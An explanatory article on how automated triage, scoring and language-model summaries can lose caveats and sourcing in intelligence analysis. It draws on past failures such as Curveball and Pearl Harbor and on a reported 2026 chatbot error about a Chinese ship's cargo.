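# Risks of automated summarization and scoring in national security analysis

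## What do AI triage, scoring and summaries do in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information about foreign governments, armed forces and other subjects into judgements that political leaders and commanders can act on. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes this as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles, so both rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them.

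Some of the raw material is secret, such as reports from recruited people, intercepted communications and images from government satellites. Open-source intelligence uses publicly available material such as news, social media, shipping records and commercial imagery, and all-source analysis combines the two. The textbook sequence runs from collection through processing, analysis and production to dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* calls this sequence an industrial-era artefact, but its stages still help show where AI has been introduced.

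Triage means deciding which incoming reports an analyst sees and in what order. Scoring means giving a report, event or situation a number or grade for relevance, reliability, hostility or likelihood. People used to do both by hand, but software now does much of this work. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate writing, can also condense hundreds of reports into a page.

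### One post on its way to a decision-maker

In an invented example, a dock worker posts on a public messaging channel, in the local language, that his cousin at the ferry company has heard the navy wants two boats kept free next week. His government has been threatening a nearby island, and a foreign intelligence service is watching for signs of an invasion. Agencies arrange their systems differently and publish little about them, so the sequence below is simplified.

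Collection software copies posts from the channels that someone chose to monitor. Analysts don't see other channels or posts deleted before the software could copy them, and they often don't see the exchange a post was replying to, such as a quarrel between neighbours.

Translation software then puts the post into English. Some languages mark hearsay in the verb. Turkish, for example, has an ending for events the speaker did not witness. English has no such ending, and a loose translation can turn "has apparently heard that the navy wants" into "the navy wants". An analyst who does not read the language cannot notice the difference.

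By evening, sixty accounts have copied the post, some with small changes. Software groups the near-identical texts and keeps one. This spares the analyst from reading all sixty, but it hides who copied whom and when. That history helps the analyst spot circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but trace back to one source. Good grouping exposes the problem, but poor grouping can treat a paraphrase as an independent report or merge a truly independent report with the first.

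The next step is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection and passes selected texts to a language model. The analyst asks whether there are signs of civilian ships being readied for military use. A common method converts every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and picks the texts closest to the question. If the system passes on twenty texts, the model bases its answer on those twenty. The answer could miss an innocent explanation, such as a notice that two ferries are due for repairs next week, because that notice ranked thirty-fifth.

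Triage ranks the remaining items and drops those that fall below a threshold, so the analyst doesn't see them. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) came out of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington advisory group, ran with an Australian think tank. It describes how people triage by hand, weighing each new item against what they already know and the current line of analysis. Practitioners at the workshops warned against filters that pass only the most relevant items, because analysts build expertise partly by reading material that turns out to be only loosely relevant.

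Suppose a post passes triage with a relevance score of 0.81. The analyst sees the score but not the reasons for it, and another post may have received the same score for very different reasons.

The model then writes its summary: "The navy has asked a ferry operator to keep two vessels available next week, according to local social media." The summary omits the cousin and the caveat (a statement of doubt or limitation attached to a claim) that this was third-hand talk. There can be more layers of processing than this. The Aspen Institute (2024) notes that the CIA's open-source tool, Osiris, uses a language model to synthesize material that earlier AI-powered workflows produced.

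Finally, a person or program drafts an assessment: "The navy is probably preparing civilian ferries for military use." A minister reads this sentence among a dozen others. To trace it back to the dock worker, she would need provenance, a record of where the claim came from and what happened to it afterward. Such errors can affect operations, as when a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, a case covered in its own section below.

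Human translators also smooth over doubts, and editors cut them for length, but an analyst can call a translator and ask about a particular verb.

### How a model produces a summary, and how it produces a score

Language models write one fragment of text at a time. The model takes in the instruction and the source documents, computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. If the summary so far runs "The navy has", the model might assign 45% to "asked", 25% to "ordered", 10% to "reserved" and tiny amounts to thousands of others (the figures are invented). Words that fit the dock worker's post get most of the probability because the post is part of the input. These probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions match a vast quantity of human writing,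 and then adjust them further towards answers that people rate highly.

No step in that loop compares the finished sentence with the post. "The navy has reserved two ferries" is a fluent continuation, so the procedure will sometimes produce it. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that its sources do not support, and SCSP attributed the problem partly to this reliance on predicting sequences. Models have become far more accurate since 2024. Designers can also add a step that checks each sentence against its source, though that step makes errors of its own. Even small error rates add up over a summary. If each sentence in a twenty-sentence summary independently had a 99% chance of being faithful, the whole summary would be free of error only about 82% of the time.

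Scores are often less like measurements than they look. If an analyst asks a language model to rate a report's reliability from 0 to 10, the model generates the "7" just as it generates words, because 7 is a probable thing to write after a text like this one. Developers train a purpose-built classifier on thousands of past reports that people have marked relevant or irrelevant, adjusting it until its output, a number between 0 and 1, separates the two groups. The classifier therefore reproduces those people's labelling mistakes. The score in a retrieval step commonly measures only how close a text's meaning is to the query, so a false rumour about ferries scores as well as a true one.

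Someone has to check these numbers against outcomes before using them as probabilities. A forecaster or machine is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many cases with known results, and the events that agencies fear most are rare.

Rarity also distorts scores through the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers the particular evidence about it. If 10 of 10,000 reports concern real preparations for an attack, a detector that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest will correctly flag 9 reports and wrongly flag about 500. A flagged report then has less than a 2% chance of concerning real preparations. An analyst who sees "90% detection rate" without the base rate could easily think the chance is 90%.

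### What analysts must state

US intelligence analysts work under written rules for expressing uncertainty. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that agencies evaluate whether their analysis properly expresses its uncertainties. A 2007 directive put this requirement into practice. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

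ICD 203 sets five general standards (objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness, use of all available sources, and sound tradecraft) and breaks the last into nine parts. Three of these parts are especially hard for machine summaries to meet. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias; state how uncertain a major judgement is and why; and keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and conclusions. The ferry sentence fails all three because it omits the cousin, gives no reason for its "probably", and does not separate an inference (military use) from a report (boats kept free).

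For probability, the directive obliges analysts to choose from one of two sets of words with fixed ranges:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
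| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood, which the table covers, is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. An analyst with twenty years of records showing that the navy holds an exercise most summers might call another one this summer "likely". The same analyst, with only the dock worker's post as evidence, might also call it "likely" that the navy will use the ferries. The likelihood is the same, but confidence is high in the exercise and low in the ferries, so a commander should not treat the two alike. Because readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

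Analysts do not always follow the ICD 203 probability scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the scale, and proposes replacing its seven categories with four. Only the two bands at the extremes are as narrow as five percentage points, and "likely" spans twenty-five, so the complaint that the scale demands judgements to within five points is overstated. But if the recollection about usage holds generally, a model that imitates past reports will use "likely" as analysts have used it, which need not mean 55–80%.

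The same writer suggests asking a chatbot for a probability and comparing it with the analyst's own. ChatGPT, given the four-part scale and a question about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, returned "possible", or 30–50%. The comparison is a reasonable way to start a discussion but would be a poor way to settle it. SCSP goes further, suggesting that agencies might treat a model as a source, like a human informant, and judge it on its past performance when nobody can explain how it reached its output.

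### What agencies use, and what they have announced

Osiris is the best-documented tool. Fortune (2024) reported in May that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. It works on unclassified material, writes annotated summaries, and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. In an interview carried by Fortune (2024) the same month, Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said Osiris was the only large-scale use of a language model the agency had disclosed. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* suggests that AI came to open-source work first because that work is rich in data, measurable and unclassified, while clandestine work is harder to speed up.

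The CIA has since gone beyond summaries and used AI to generate a whole intelligence report for the first time. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in a speech on 9 April 2026 and said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, or makes clear whether an analyst checked it before it went out, so they show that the CIA can generate a report with AI but provide little evidence of how well it can do so.

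The rest of Ellis's speech described plans for AI "co-workers" that will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and triage material for human review. Semafor reports that the CIA aims to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years, and Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds his assurance that people will keep making the important decisions. Ellis also promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgements, because a first draft begins the work that Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, places at the heart of analysis: forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations and assessing confidence.

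The Pentagon's platform is much larger and much less specialized. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for office work and other tasks. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) cites a defence official who said that 1.7 million out of 3 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them almost daily. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, so the officials were probably counting differently or from different dates. Both figures include everyone from payroll clerks to planners, so we can't tell from them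 how many people use the tools for intelligence.

Heavy use of GenAI.mil also does not mean heavy use on classified information. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved the new chatbot for unclassified work. Harper reports a stated intention to extend the most capable commercial models to the secret and top-secret networks. Other models already run on those networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes a fast-tracked change of supplier for AI work on classified systems after a dispute over the limits that Anthropic, a US AI company, places on military uses of its models.

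Much less is public about Britain. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that the UK agencies are "likely" using AI for summaries, translation, profiling and picking out key information. The group says it combined limited public information with assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. Semafor states more firmly that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but does not specify for what. Some British use is therefore established, and it is reasonable to infer that this includes summarizing reports.

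### The case for the tools

The strongest argument for using AI in this work is the volume of material. If a team of ten receives 20,000 items a day and each member reads one a minute for eight hours without a break, the team will read 4,800 and leave more than three-quarters unread. SCSP points out that analysts who gather and weigh evidence by hand are more likely to miss a key piece, including the piece that contradicts their main argument. Software can also spot a sudden spike in reporting from one town that no single reader would notice.

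The volume of foreign-language material strengthens the case for automation. Mulchandani described the CIA as using AI tools other than language models to process huge amounts of it, including video. No agency could hire enough linguists to watch it all. Under ICD 203, analysis should be timely and draw on all available sources, and an agency that leaves most of its collection unread falls short on both.

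Officials also cite competition as a reason to adopt AI. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, wrote that China's intelligence services were already using AI to identify foreign intelligence officers. CIA Director John Ratcliffe, quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, argued that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". He is right that waiting for one makes no sense, since no such approach exists for human analysts either, but this does not settle which risks are worth taking. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, writing as a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, worries that platforms that reward speed and easy reading gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, while rarely causing an error that anyone notices at the time.

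How much an agency gains from a summary depends on what would have happened to the report without the software. Probably no one would have read the dock worker's post, so even a summary that leaves out detail helps. But an analyst would have read a cable from a well-placed agent in full, and relying on the same kind of summary would lose detail.

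## How did intelligence judgements fail before language models?

Analysts who read every cable in full still lost important details. Governments have investigated several of these failures at length, and scholars have debated the causes since the early 1960s. Their findings are a fair standard for judging tools that sort and condense reports, because people have done the same work imperfectly for decades.

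### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States, even though its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic cables. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the country could have had so many warnings and still been so unprepared. She distinguished signals, meaning evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of material that points elsewhere or nowhere. She argued that American officers had the signals but could not tell them from the noise until the attack.

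In September 1941 the United States intercepted a cable in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight this looks like a request for a bombing map, but Tokyo was also collecting reports of ship movements from Panama, Manila and the American west coast. Officers in Washington attributed the request to Japanese thoroughness and never passed it to the commanders in Hawaii. When the Navy warned those commanders of war in late November, it named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets.

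In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling worried less about unskilled reading of signals than about "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant a routine fixation on a few familiar dangers. Triage software could help with the volume of messages that overwhelmed the officers of 1941. It could set the Honolulu cable beside every other request for ship positions, and an analyst might then notice that Tokyo wanted zones only for Pearl Harbor. But it could just as easily repeat the failure, because a classifier trained on those officers' past choices would rank the cable low. The officers were focused on Southeast Asia.

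The absence of expected signals can be a warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, analyzed Pearl Harbor using Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising a probability as each piece of evidence comes in. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. A ranking of incoming reports cannot include one that never arrived, so an agency that wants to detect this kind of warning needs a separate check for it.

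### How doubts about Curveball disappeared

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their joint written judgement. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a search team, found no biological or chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

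Two American inquiries examined the intelligence reports behind the prewar estimate on Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), concluded that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the reporting or were not supported by it. The Silberman–Robb commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, found in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) that the claim about mobile germ-weapon plants came almost entirely from one man, codenamed Curveball.

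Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, told his story to a European intelligence service that would not let American officers question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters put his words into a third language, and officers of the Pentagon's human intelligence service translated the result back into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, these officers sent out almost 100 reports from him. They saw their role as passing on information and did not try to establish whether he was honest, which they thought was the analysts' job. From their desks, the analysts could check only whether the story was consistent and technically possible.

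There were reasons to doubt Curveball, the Iraqi source who described mobile biological weapons laboratories, well before the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the trailers he described supposedly used, but analysts dismissed this evidence, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. An American who met him in May 2000 thought he seemed hungover and found that he spoke excellent English, although the European service handling him had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service, which still believed much of his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

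Over the same two years the wording became firmer. The two inquiries quote these successive versions of the biological weapons claim:

| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special report for policymakers | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production; "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Report by CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
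| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, to senators | "we know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | Key judgements of the classified estimate | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents |
| October 2002 | Public white paper | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents |

Curveball supplied most of the new information behind the change. The estimate's drafters called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his reports were technically plausible, though an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was trustworthy. They also attributed the information about mobile plants to multiple sources, although he had provided about 100 reports and the others one each.

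In December 2002 a CIA operations officer told a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst defended him just as firmly. The next day an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote a memo about the meeting. He opened it with the finding that the agencies had judged the source credible after "an exhaustive review", and put the doubts in a question-and-answer section further down. The Silberman–Robb commission observed that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it rose through the hierarchy. Senior officials give conflicting accounts of who told whom about the doubts, but Secretary of State Colin Powell heard none of them. He used Curveball's claim in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, even though he was trying to strip doubtful material from it.

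Some caveats disappeared for ordinary editorial reasons. The body of the estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, "although credible evidence is limited". The drafters left that clause out of the key judgements, partly for lack of space. The agencies twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about it than before the 1991 Gulf War. The white paper's editors then cut the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, along with an Air Force dissent on the purpose of Iraq's drones. They also added that Iraq might use biological agents against the US homeland, a phrase that was not in the classified judgement on those agents.

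The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, was the shortest product and had the least room to express doubt. The commission found headlines more alarming than the text beneath them, and a "daily drumbeat" of reports that seemed to confirm one another even when they came from one source. The evidence on tone is limited because the commission saw only a selection of the articles and the White House refused to give the Senate committee any.

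In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found in July 2004 that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had not made clear how thin the underlying intelligence was. The dossier also included a claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the claim probably referred to battlefield munitions.

People made all of these cuts, usually under a word limit or a deadline. A language model told to write ten key judgements on one page has to either keep or cut the phrase "although credible evidence is limited". Human readers also made mistakes about plain content. In December 2003 the Pentagon officer chiefly responsible for Curveball's reports told the Senate committee in writing that Curveball had never claimed his project made biological agents. The officer had misread the reports in his haste, and his service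 sent a correction a month later.

Software could label every sentence with the number of sources behind it and whether any officer had met them. Those labels would have changed how the mobile-plant claim looked on the page, but they depend on records that the agencies often didn't have. An analyst reading a series of CIA reports usually could not tell whether they came from one source or several.

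### Layering and false corroboration

The estimate's chemical weapons figures had a different weakness, layering, which means building a new judgement on earlier ones without carrying forward their uncertainty. In one example the Senate committee traced, analysts first judged that a particular type of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical munitions in the spring of 2002. From those movements, they judged that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of its stockpile in the past year.

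Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right if the one below it was right. The chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. On the scale that US analysts now use, that is "unlikely", even though any single step would be "likely".

The Silberman–Robb commission reported that satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and that analysts did not know how far the targeting had changed. They saw more activity at ammunition depots and inferred that Iraq was doing more, but much of the increase may have come from the extra pictures. The same mistake is easy to make with open sources. If an agency monitoring a foreign navy adds 200 channels to its list in March, the number of alarming posts it finds will rise that month even if the navy is doing nothing new.

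Analysts also based judgements about one subject on judgements about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. They moved away from that view because of Curveball's reports on biological weapons, reasoning that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

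Analysts believed they had independent support for Curveball, but almost all of it proved unreliable. An Iraqi asylum seeker who had described transportable plants retracted his account in October 2003. In May 2002 the Pentagon's intelligence service issued a notice that another man, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. But it did not recall his original report, so analysts were using it again by July, and it went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech. A retrieval system could easily make the same mistake by finding the report but missing the notice, unless someone had linked the two documents.

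Satellite images also appeared to support Curveball, since they showed buildings where he had said they were. The operations officer at the December meeting pointed out that this proved only that he had been there. Confirming the details that are easy to check is weak evidence for the part of a story that is hard to check, and a tool that counts matching details would need to separate the two.

Circular reporting also happened between countries. Allied services exchanged reports but concealed their sources, so several services could rely on the same person without knowing it. The commission cited this sharing as one reason Western services agreed so closely about Iraq. A similar loop occurred in Washington when a senior official asked follow-up questions about an article. The answers often went out as further articles, and other readers could take the growing number of articles as a sign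 that the topic was important. Soviet officers had a related problem in the 1980s with RYaN, a programme that scored signs of a Western nuclear attack.

Software that groups copied reports could help, but a tool such as Osiris, which works from the output of earlier AI steps, adds more layers of summary. If the first summary changes "may have been moving" to "moved", a summary based on it cannot recover the "may".

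### Settling on one explanation too early

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, collected psychological research for analysts in a 1999 book that the agency published. His central point was that people tend to perceive what they expect to perceive, so they need more evidence to recognize something unexpected. In one experiment he described, people watched a blurred picture slowly come into focus. Those who started with a blurrier version needed a clearer picture before they recognized it, because they had already made a guess and held on to it.

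Heuer also described a study in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted race results from 5 pieces of information about the horses, then from 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed the same, while their confidence rose steadily. An analyst with a summary of 400 reports may likewise feel much surer than one who has read 20 of them, without being right more often.

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed for the CIA why its analysts had failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, whose government collapsed in early 1979. The analysts had assumed that the Shah would use force if the protests became a real threat to him, so when he did not, they took this as a sign that the protests were not a real threat. Only the collapse itself could have shown that reasoning to be wrong.

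Analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq's aluminium tubes. Most agencies judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Yet the tubes matched the size and material of those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but CIA analysts called this a cover story. When international inspectors examined the evidence in Iraq and agreed with the rocket explanation, the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling them.

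Israel made the opposite error in 1973, when it discounted a real threat. Its military intelligence chiefs held that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles able to reach Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the Conception". The theory had held up that spring, when the intelligence chief thought war unlikely, Israel took costly precautions anyway, and no attack came.

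In early October 1973 Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. An Israeli intelligence lieutenant wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was preparation for war, but his superior did not send them on. Soviet families began flying out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October the intelligence staff issued a paper that listed the Egyptian preparations in detail but still rated the probability of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, hours after a well-placed Egyptian source had persuaded Israel's leaders that war was coming that day.

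The paper of 5 October kept most of the relevant facts, and checking its individual sentences against the reports would have turned up few errors. The mistake was in its conclusion, which came from the theory.

A written consensus can also hide disagreement. The CIA and the US Department of Energy both judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA would not have reached that view without the aluminium tubes. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else and relied on Iraq's other purchases. The estimate's drafters recorded the department's dissent on the tubes, but the phrase "most agencies" still made the two judgements seem to support each other when their arguments were incompatible. A model that condenses twelve agency papers into a majority view would hide the same kind of disagreement unless it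 was instructed to compare the agencies' reasons as well as their conclusions.

A model could help here by listing the evidence against a leading explanation in seconds, a job that structured analytic techniques such as devil's advocacy assign to people. But the results still depend on the question, so an analyst who asks for signs that the tubes suit centrifuges will get signs that they do.

More open-minded analysis might not have corrected the mistaken judgement that Iraq had banned weapons. Jervis later argued that the judgement was a plausible reading of the evidence, and that better work would have lowered the analysts' confidence without reversing their conclusion. The Silberman–Robb commission came close to agreeing. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about what they did not know, but doubted that considering Iraq's politics would have changed the outcome.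 If so, much of the benefit of better tradecraft would have been better calibration. Analysts would have reported with low confidence that Iraq probably had such weapons, and disclosed that the claim about mobile plants relied mainly on one source. This would have been less valuable than the right answer, but it could have mattered to someone deciding whether to invade.

### Leaders, collectors and hindsight

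Some scholars think this line of inquiry focuses on the wrong problem. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures result more often from leaders' psychology than from analysts missing the relevant data. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and even the best summary cannot help if the leader has already made a decision.

Iraq gives this argument some support. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift from earlier assessments to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers were unduly influencing the agencies. Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues from declassified documents that the public campaign for war began before the intelligence judgements meant to justify it. Both American inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis, and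 analysts uniformly told the commission that it had not. But the commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that without such an examination, nobody could say whether the agencies needed more pushing or had already been pushed too much.

Leaders can also be selective about which analysis they heed. The Kerr Group (2004), a team of former senior intelligence officers, concluded that policymakers had been receptive to the analysis of Iraq's weapons, which was wrong, and had paid little attention to the analysis of its politics and society, which was largely right.

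Other critics blame intelligence collection. The Senate committee found that the agencies had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on weapons after 1998. A summarizer cannot supply the missing reports, though it could make the gap prominent.

Better summaries could still have achieved something, though these objections limit how much. Powell was looking for weak claims to remove. Members of Congress read the estimate, and the public had only the white paper. The lost caveats mattered for readers who had not yet made up their minds.

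Betts also doubted the usual remedies. He judged worst-case analysis, devil's advocacy, reorganization and new incentives for analysts either impractical, because leaders lack the time, or "mixed blessings" that create new problems while solving old ones. The Iraq estimate illustrates his point. US agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and critics had attacked them for failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks of September 2001. Analysts who had learned both lessons were quick to connect dots in 2002. Sharing more reports between services helps them catch signals they would otherwise miss, but it also increases circular reporting if the sources' identities are withheld. Lowering a triage threshold involves a similar trade-off, because it lets through both more signals and more noise.

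All of these case studies suffer from hindsight. Heuer described an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. When later asked to recall their estimates for events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Hindsight also affects readers of an inquiry, to whom the wall in the satellite image now looks decisive. In 2001 it was one awkward fact beside dozens of consistent reports, about a government that had hidden a large weapons programme ten years earlier. The analysts' habit of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment would have helped them in 1990.

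The Senate committee's staff tried to correct for hindsight by disregarding post-war discoveries, as far as they could, until they had finished analysing the pre-war reports. They still found that the reporting did not support the judgements. This precaution strengthens their finding, although by then they all knew that the searches in Iraq were not finding the expected weapons.

Commissions also investigate disasters, not cases where an analyst dropped a caveat from a claim that turned out to be true, or where a theory like Israel's led analysts to correctly dismiss another false alarm. The cases therefore show in detail how doubts, sources and alternatives get lost, but not how often such a loss leads to a wrong judgement.

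## How did a chatbot's error nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because of a chatbot's error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, relying on anonymous sources. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from their article.

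### What CNN reported

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for US special forces in the Pacific. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.

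The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the report went up the chain of command. It circulated within the military, and commanders planned an interception. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding.

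The support for these details varies. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN sets out its sourcing:

| Detail | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those people |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other person |
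| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |

The four anonymous sources may not be independent, since some of them may have read the same internal account. The many outlets that repeated the story add no confirmation because they all relied on CNN.

Some retellings also changed the facts. CNN wrote that officials examined the analyst's report and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within a day, credits the analyst with finding the error that, in CNN's account, the analyst had missed.

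### What is not public

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The ship's name, flag and owner are also undisclosed, according to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a personal newsletter. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also did not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The newsletter quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so knowing which type it was might reveal less about the model than about which documents it could access.

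The kind of error is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, and the chatbot may have invented the link to nuclear weapons. But CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, could also mean that it mistook an ambiguous item for a weapons part, since many pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. Or the chatbot may have accurately repeated a rumour from an intercept.

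These possibilities call for different remedies. Checking each sentence against its source would catch an invented link. It would probably miss an overconfident reading of an ambiguous item, and it would not catch a false rumour copied accurately from the source.

Recent events may have made the finding easier to believe. That spring, Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen reported in *US intelligence indicates China is preparing weapons shipment to Iran* that China appeared ready to send Iran new air defence systems. In December 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the newsletter, US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile programme. No public information connects either event to the ship.

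The December boarding is also a reason to be cautious about the phrase "almost started a war", which is one person's judgement. The Americans removed the cargo and let the ship go, and no war followed. Sending armed troops onto a Chinese ship over a false accusation, in the middle of another war, would have been more dangerous, but nobody can say how likely China would have been to respond with force.

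### Where a check could have stopped it

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error by opening the documents behind the chatbot's answer and looking for the passage that mentioned nuclear components. It is unclear whether the tool showed which documents it had used. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that preventing such errors requires the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources. A chatbot that merges public records with intercepts can make that check look finished when it isn't, because its answer appears to rest on both kinds of evidence even if only one of them, or neither, supports the claim about the cargo.

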